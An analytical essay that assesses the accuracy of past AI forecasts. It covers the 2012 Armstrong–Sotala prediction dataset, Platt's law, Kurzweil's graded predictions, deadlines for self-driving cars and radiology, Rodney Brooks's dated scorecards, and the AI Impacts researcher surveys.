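By 2012 there were enough published dates to study as a group. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. They collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. If someone gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later version by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, shows how much the results depend on the way predictions are converted to years. (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later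 name.) Armstrong's rule can put "AI will come within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than "AI will come in about 100 years", although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person had implied that AI was more likely than not. It also removed duplicates, survey results and some unsuitable entries, and added a few predictions, which left 65. With these changes to the entries alone, the median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. Using AI Impacts' dates instead moved it to 2037.

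Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) chose. When graphed, the experts' predictions looked almost the same as the non-experts', and both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. This fitted earlier research that found experts do well when they get quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI do not get.

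The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry appears 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. The mistake put Darrach, the *Life* journalist, among the experts and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts. Five people were in both groups.

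Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. The table gives his percentages, as Grace published them, and AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
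| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups differ, although the medians come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. Their work may have led them to expect AI soon, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it.

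The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Short-range predictions come due first, so they are the first to fail. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions have a shorter average range than the whole set, although forecasters' attitudes haven't changed. If failed predictions match the whole set, as they did in the real data, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

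AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found that both groups placed human-level AI a similar number of years away, though most of the predictions came from a single period of about twenty years. The six made before 1980 all gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that five of the 65 cleaned predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the sample. One of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded the institute that commissioned the collection, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. A search through another network,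 such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different dates. People who volunteer a date in public also seem to expect AI sooner than similar people who answer surveys. The survey gave later dates in about half of AI Impacts' comparisons, by something like a decade.

Even a bigger sample would not have shown which forecasters were good at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Nobody had built it by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and the others could not yet be checked.

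### Platt's law

In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that, as the writer Charles Platt had noticed, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

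Platt's remark later became "Platt's law", which holds that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts fit it fairly well. In 1959 he guessed about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited the law to criticize Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast from Open Philanthropy that gave a date 32 years ahead.

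Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes a test of Platt's law by Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher. He drew a line through AI Impacts' data thirty years ahead of each prediction's date, and it looked about right. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy suspected that people were ignoring the outliers when they looked at the graph. Barnett then fitted a regression line, which did not match the law well and implied that predictions made in 2020 would be more than thirty years ahead. After he removed every date beyond 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median prediction was 25 years ahead. Predicted dates have clearly moved later since 1960, but Astral Codex Ten finds it much less obvious that they kept doing so after 1980.

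Even if forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away, that wouldn't prove that forecasters were careless. Someone who assumes a constant chance of about 2.3% a year that it arrives will say "thirty years" in 1980 and, if it still hasn't arrived, "thirty years" again in 2010. AI Impacts also notes that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed. The constant distance is a problem only if forecasters learned something in between that should have changed their estimate of the yearly chance, and by 2010 AI researchers surely had.

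The law has not held since about 2020. If it had, people would now be predicting human-level AI for 2056. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates moved from the middle of the century towards the near term over the five years to early 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, gives the current range as the late 2020s to the 2040s, excluding people who expect present methods to fail.

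A related suspicion, known as the Maes–Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The evidence for it is weaker still. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people would also predict nearer dates, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far off their predicted dates were (−0.017).

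### Dates from computer hardware

Some forecasters tried to calculate a date instead of guessing one. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the human brain does, projected the growth of computer power, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. It didn't, though his projection of computer power was very accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, computers reached the level he had forecast for 2010 two years early, in 2008. His estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second, was a hundredth of the one in Bio Anchors, but at the usual rate of progress that gap changes the forecast date by only a few years.

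One explanation is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. Bio Anchors estimated that running such a system would take about 10¹⁶ operations per second and that training it would take about 10³³ operations in total. A computer just fast enough to run the system would need roughly three billion years to train it. Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. He points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, and that nobody would expect AI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. He argues that computing power is no better a guide unless AI uses it in much the same way as brains do.

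Armstrong and Sotala make a similar criticism by separating "grind", steady work at a fairly predictable pace, from insight. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is mostly grind. A date based on it holds for AI only if AI needs no new ideas, and many forecasters didn't justify that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight because mathematicians seldom predict when a major problem will be solved, and its age suggested that a proof was not close. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in 2026. Armstrong and Sotala's caution was still reasonable, because nothing known in 2012 pointed to a proof in that year.

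Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, fitted evolution, technology and future AI to a single exponential curve. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to grade it. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked in a different random order, so that those who stopped early did not all skip the same statements. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147.

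The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, and Slashdot reported that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. All the volunteers rejected his claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and ears, along with several other predictions about virtual reality. They gave the highest rating for accuracy to his prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue.

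These percentages are hard to interpret without a base rate. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, since many of the statements were quite specific, but nobody wrote down what an informed person in 1999 would have predicted. The list also counts "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as two predictions. One grader marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two on this pair despite being wrong about intelligent roads.

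Some of the errors were about dates. One reader of the gradings noted in 2020 that several software predictions for 2019, such as translation apps that people use in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the last few years. Kurzweil also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. That seems to have become true in 2020, but because of a pandemic.

### Forecasts that are still open

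On 31 December 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published a forecast closer to a full distribution of arrival dates. He gave human-level AI a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so late dates form a long tail. The mean was about 16 years away and the mode about 13. Their ratio equals *e* raised to the power 1.5*σ*², where *σ* measures the spread, so *σ* is about 0.37 and the median is about 15 years out, at the end of 2026.

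Legg therefore put about half of his probability on dates that have now passed. If human-level AI has not arrived, the outcome so far favours someone who had ruled it out before 2027 over Legg by a factor of only about 2. Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. This forecast was wrong, because by the end of 2019 separate systems could do most of these things but no single system combined them.

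Legg now distinguishes between minimal and full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds by 2028 to minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His date has hardly moved since 2011 if it refers to minimal AGI, but has slipped to the early 2030s if it refers to full AGI. He may also have the order wrong, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before most people would agree that it can do everything an ordinary office worker does.

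Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI specialists in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Thirty years late |
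| Good | 1962 | Machines that outdo human scientists by 1978 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI by 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open for four more years |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI, mean date 2028 | Open, about half the probability used up |
| Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open under strict rules |
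| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | Even odds by 2040 to 2050 | Open |

Compared with the current range of the late 2020s to the 2040s, Vinge's and Legg's dates look early but quite possible, and the survey's look late. That is a big change from 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala had only failed forecasts to examine. Vinge's forecast may be hard to judge even in 2030 because, like Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", it doesn't specify how many abilities are required.

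### Knowing what but not when

Kurzweil has said he began studying the pace of technology because so many technology businesses fail through bad timing (IEEE Spectrum, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*). In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern doubts that such study can help these businesses much. Gwern's main evidence is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, which was trying to invent the future of computing. Reading it decades later, Gwern found descriptions throughout of technology that had become ordinary in the 1990s and 2000s, including broadband and pocket-sized computers. Few of the people in the book became rich from these ideas, because they had started a few years too early or too late.

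Gwern thinks this happens because an attractive idea is obvious long before it is practical. Inventors foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, but a usable headset needed small, cheap screens, which came only after manufacturers had made smartphones by the billion. No virtual-reality project could have solved that problem alone. Researchers rarely advise waiting twenty years, since that would leave them without a job, and entrepreneurs keep trying in case the missing parts have just become good enough. Eventually one of them succeeds, mostly through luck, and the others turn out to have had the right idea too early. Society benefits from these repeated attempts, even though most of the people who make them fail.

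In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years and broadly agreed that hardware was not the chief obstacle. The range, which runs to about 2070, still looks reasonable, but Gwern estimates that the hardware of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million.

However, the argument is vulnerable to selection. Suppose technologists propose 100 inventions, 30 of them eventually appear at unpredictable times, and people forget the other 70. Every remembered proposal will then have correctly predicted an invention but not its date, even if the technologists had no skill at choosing. Gwern accepts that survivorship and hindsight distort the histories of successful companies. Using a book from 1988 helps, because nobody could later delete its bad ideas. But Gwern does not count the book's hits and misses, and the Media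 Lab may be better remembered than less successful laboratories. And because ideas only have to work "eventually", one that hasn't worked yet could still count as a success later.

Complete lists of predictions look less impressive. Graders put Kurzweil's statements for 2019 on the false side two-thirds of the time. *Futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022) gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. These gradings count a late arrival as a miss, so they can't refute Gwern's claim either. A proper test would regrade the same lists every ten years and record which failed predictions had since come true, and how late. Kurzweil's 277 statements for 2009 and 2019 would be a good place to start, since they include the ideas that never arrived.

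## 2015 to 2020: public deadlines for self-driving cars and radiology

In the second half of the 2010s, engineers and executives began setting deadlines for AI to take over particular jobs. Their forecasts were narrower than Kurzweil's, and we can now check nearly all of them because their deadlines have passed.

Many of these forecasts treat three events as one: an AI system can do a task in a test (*capability*), regulators allow it and customers use it (*deployment*), and employers then need fewer people for the work (*replacement*). Decades can separate these events. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. Cringely (2019), in *Prediction 4*, recalls that Caterpillar had a self-driving harvester in the mid-1990s, but that the company's lawyers blocked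 its sale because of the legal liability.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks people often make bad forecasts by jumping between stages like these. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration and that software typically takes another 20 or more to spread. He writes that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of wide use. He bases these figures on a few examples, such as the operating system Unix, and chatbots have spread much faster than he estimates for software.

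### Driverless cars

In a March 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said it was "hard to say" when Google could release its car. He added that his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". Taken literally, this was a forecast that self-driving cars would replace human driving to the point that a teenager would have no need to drive by late 2019. ITPro's headline, *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*, reduced it to a forecast of deployment, which is much easier to meet. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the aim four months later and still put the licence four and a half years away, so the deadline is uncertain by a few months.

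Google's project, which became the company Waymo, had cars running without a human driver before Urmson's deadline, at least in one place. *Waymo Announces Self-Driving Car Breakthrough* (Brasuell, 2017) reported in November 2017 that Waymo's technicians were already hailing them. Waymo opened such rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after the deadline. American teenagers still get driving licences, and when Urmson's son was two months short of the age for a learner's permit, Urmson conceded in an interview on Self Driving Cars 360 that "obviously we're not quite there" and that nobody in the field had understood how hard the problem was.

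By June 2019 his forecasts were more cautious. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him as expecting "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50 years. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025, so the number in mid-2024, at the end of the five years, was very probably within his range.

In the 2015 talk, Urmson also made an undated claim, which has held up better than the date. He argued that carmakers would not get to a driverless car by gradually improving driver assistance, any more than he could learn to fly by practising jumping. By his rough figures, human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident once every 100,000 miles, and a self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match human drivers, the car could therefore make only one such mistake in 100 million decisions. When the host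 named Tesla as a company taking the driver-assistance route, Urmson agreed that it was a dead end.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, set much bolder deadlines. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla missed both deadlines. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that the taxi service Tesla started in Austin in 2025 had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2025 Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of December, but by November he promised only to double the fleet. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote in July 2026 that every Tesla taxi still had an employee on board or in a car following it. So far this supports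 Urmson's side of the argument, though Tesla may yet prove him wrong.

Established carmakers also announced launch dates. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such predictions by executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true by then, even late. He uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, so it probably leans towards the boldest dates. His count is also strict, because he doesn't accept a car as driverless if people help it remotely.

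How accurate the forecasts look depends a good deal on when someone reviews them. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 when one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The company suspended the service that year and later closed it. At the start of 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as vindicated, because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets.

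Waymo has grown quickly since then. Its driverless service operated in 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and reproduces Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 cars in the ten areas with the largest fleets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo announced the new coverage in October.

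*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive there. Driverless cars are clearly in use, but there is little sign that they have replaced drivers on the scale people expected. Waymo's fleet is less than 1% of the million robotaxis Musk predicted, and other people now do some of the driver's work. Remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

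### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped start the current period of AI, made his forecast about radiology at a conference in 2016. MRIquestions' *Is the singularity near* quotes it at unusual length. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists "now", and compared a radiologist to a cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would "do better than radiologists", then added, "It might be ten years". Many later accounts leave out this addition, although it moves the deadline from late 2021 to late 2026.

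The longer limit has therefore only just run out. One reader, in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took the forecast to mean that by November 2026 AI should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. Hinton was less definite, saying AI would "do better than radiologists" without specifying which parts of the job he meant. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, considers the forecast that AI would take over diagnosis to be within Hinton's expertise, but not the advice to stop training radiologists.

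AI can now do some radiology tasks. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44%. But Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, reports that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. This was true in 2025, but AI has improved a lot since, so the grade for capability is less certain than the other two.

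Hospitals use these tools, but rules and insurance slow their adoption. A developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients.

AI hasn't begun to replace radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* cites a study by the American College of Radiology that projects a steadily growing workforce until 2055. One reason is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Gans's book, *Prediction Machines*, listed five tasks that would stay with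 people in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. That forecast has held up better than Hinton's, probably because Gans and his co-authors had studied what radiologists do.

In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. Limiting the claim to image analysis makes the forecast more defensible but undermines his advice to stop training radiologists, since hospitals would still have to train people for the other two-thirds of the job.

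A less famous forecast from the same year looks better. *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?* (Ridley, 2016) reports that Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic thought AI could begin writing reports on basic studies, such as chest X-rays, in as little as five years. He expected computers to do most diagnostic imaging in 15 to 20 years, without taking radiologists' jobs. It is too early to judge the 15-to-20-year forecast, but he has been right about jobs so far.

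| Claim | Capability | Deployment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson: no need for a licence by late 2019 | Met in one area in 2017 | About a year late, in one area | Missed, still far off |
| Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed | Missed, small service since 2025 | Missed |
| Carmakers: 18 launches by 2025 | Partly met, by GM's Cruise | None met, by Brooks's strict count | Not reached |
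| Hinton: better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 | Met for some findings, not the whole job | Partly met, as an aid | Missed, demand has risen |

### A sceptic who gave dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he would be 95. He complained that pundits made wild predictions without taking responsibility for them. His predictions have dates but no probabilities. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028" means by then. Some entries have both an earliest and a latest date. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

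Brooks based his dates on how much of a technology people had already built and used at scale. He considered electric cars easy because they reuse a century of car manufacturing, and he considered anything that nobody had shown in a laboratory to be a long way off. He also tested his method on the earlier move to a new system of internet addresses. The method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 the new system carried at most about 20% of traffic. He therefore had reason to think even his dates might be too early.

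| Prediction | Date given | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo had something very close by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | 14 cities in September |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from van to hallway | NET 2025 | None that Brooks accepts |
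| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Disputed |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Not happening |

Many of Brooks's successes are "no earlier than" (NET) predictions that came true because the event had not yet happened. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* makes this point about several of the 14 predictions he had counted as accurate by January 2023. Writing "NET 2100" beside every item would have produced an even better record. It is more informative to compare his predictions with what informed people expected at the time. The executives in his chart expected driverless cars within a few years, and his forecast on that question was much more accurate than theirs.

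Brooks's biggest error on cars was to predict too late a date. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, "8 years earlier than I predicted". However, he doesn't count it as a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely, and he has created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) had already ruled out services with a human operating the car remotely.

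The help also matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Still, the staff advise the cars rather than steer them, and passengers ride with nobody at the wheel, so an outside grader would probably judge this prediction too pessimistic.

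In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his 50-city prediction to allow remote help and declared himself right 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and didn't see how it could then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo had reached 14 by September. If it keeps adding the same number of cities each month, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will pass 50 in the summer of 2027 and he will be wrong. He is more likely right than wrong, but it was too early to declare the prediction correct.

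Brooks's record on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is mixed. He counts them as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he predicted for 2023 to 2027, and he was correct that the key paper had already appeared, in June 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they hardly count as something beyond it. When a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning wasn't going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would move to a new "poster child". On that reading the prediction came true, but it was fairly safe.

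Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, with a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. He marks this as too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory of their own. But by January 2026, several chatbots could save notes about a user and use them in later conversations, so another grader might count the prediction as correct. His worst miss was an undated prediction in the 2018 post that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", each doing one kind of task. Within about five years, a single language model could translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

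Brooks is dropping his long tables of dates, though he will still grade the remaining entries as they come due. He has added five "directional predictions" for the decade through 2035, which say what will happen but not in which year. Some will be hard to grade. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", but he doesn't define "pathetic".

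### Late or wrong

Hinton's defence, that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, has some merit. A reader of Brooks's first scorecard wrote that driverless cars would never truly work on open roads. Waymo has proved that reader wrong, and deployment came only about a year later than Urmson forecast. Anyone deciding in 2015 whether to work on the technology would have done better to listen to Urmson.

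A missed deadline still counts against a forecast, because people act on dates. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Radiology Business' *Radiology resident thumbs nose at Nobel Prize winner* quotes the same resident as saying that the specialty had a "historic labor shortage" eight years after the forecast. Without its date, Hinton's forecast amounts to saying that AI will eventually read scans better than people do, which would have been little help to a student choosing a specialty. Hinton also earns limited credit for that undated claim, since Gans recalls no pushback from the other researchers on stage.

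Driverless taxis came after most of the promised dates, but they are now spreading from city to city, so the forecasts of their deployment can fairly be called "late but coming true". The replacement of radiologists, however, has not started. Ten years after Hinton's advice, the available figures for training places, vacancies and pay have all moved in the opposite direction.

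## 2016 to 2024: four surveys of AI researchers

Musk, Hinton and Brooks chose to publish their forecasts, and people remember them partly because they were bold. A survey can also reach researchers who would never volunteer a date. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace kept the questions almost the same, so the answers show how the field's expectations changed as the technology improved.

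### Whom Grace asked, and what

For the first two rounds, Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, for which the team added four more conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Only 45 of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so a change between those rounds mostly reflects different people answering the same questions.

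Most of the questions ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. In 2023, Grace's team kept the survey short by asking each respondent about only four of the 39 tasks, which still produced about 250 estimates per task.

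Half of the respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in a year for each. The others see dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and fill in a probability for each.

These definitions are much clearer than anything Simon or Minsky offered, but nobody can directly observe what a laboratory could do if it tried. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but when there is none, the task may be too hard or laboratories may not have tried it. Grading the survey by demonstrations therefore dates some tasks too late, which makes the researchers look more optimistic than they were.

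### The 2016 forecasts, ten years on

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, graded the 2016 forecasts by comparing the median answer for each of the survey's 32 tasks with the year in which AI first succeeded. He counted six tasks that AI achieved sooner than the median forecast and six that it achieved later. Only the result for *Angry Birds*, a mobile game, fell outside the respondents' 90% range. The respondents correctly predicted 2023 for high-school history essays. Alexander found this accuracy "mind-boggling".

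His list is a little less balanced than his summary. At least eight tasks on it were late. AI managed three of them after the median date and still hadn't managed the other five, although their medians had passed. He also counts transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video as early successes, but marks both as not yet achieved when he grades the 2022 round. Correcting this would leave four early tasks and eight late ones. That would suggest the researchers were mildly optimistic, although some of the apparent optimism may come from grading by demonstrations.

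The biggest change since 2023 is in mathematics. The table shows the clearest cases. The medians for both rounds and the dates up to 2023 are Alexander's.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it | Compared with the 2016 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 | 40 years early |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 | 26 years early |
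| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | On time |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | On time |
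| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 1 year late |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft* players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Late |

The Putnam is an annual competition for North American undergraduates, and the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The problems were public by then, so the model could have seen solutions in training, but AI has since proved results that no student could have proved.

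The theorem-proving forecast was even further out. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. This may not satisfy the full question, which requires an AI that routinely and autonomously proves such theorems and also comes up with them, because mathematicians had already posed the open problems. But AI will probably meet that last condition before 2066.

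Missing by forty years is a smaller error than it sounds, because a forecaster who gives an event the same chance every year and puts the median 50 years away has given it a 13% chance of happening within the first ten. The same calculation gives 16% for the Putnam by 2025. The typical respondent in 2016 probably considered both outcomes unlikely but possible. The two misses are also closely related rather than independent, since both depend on mathematical reasoning.

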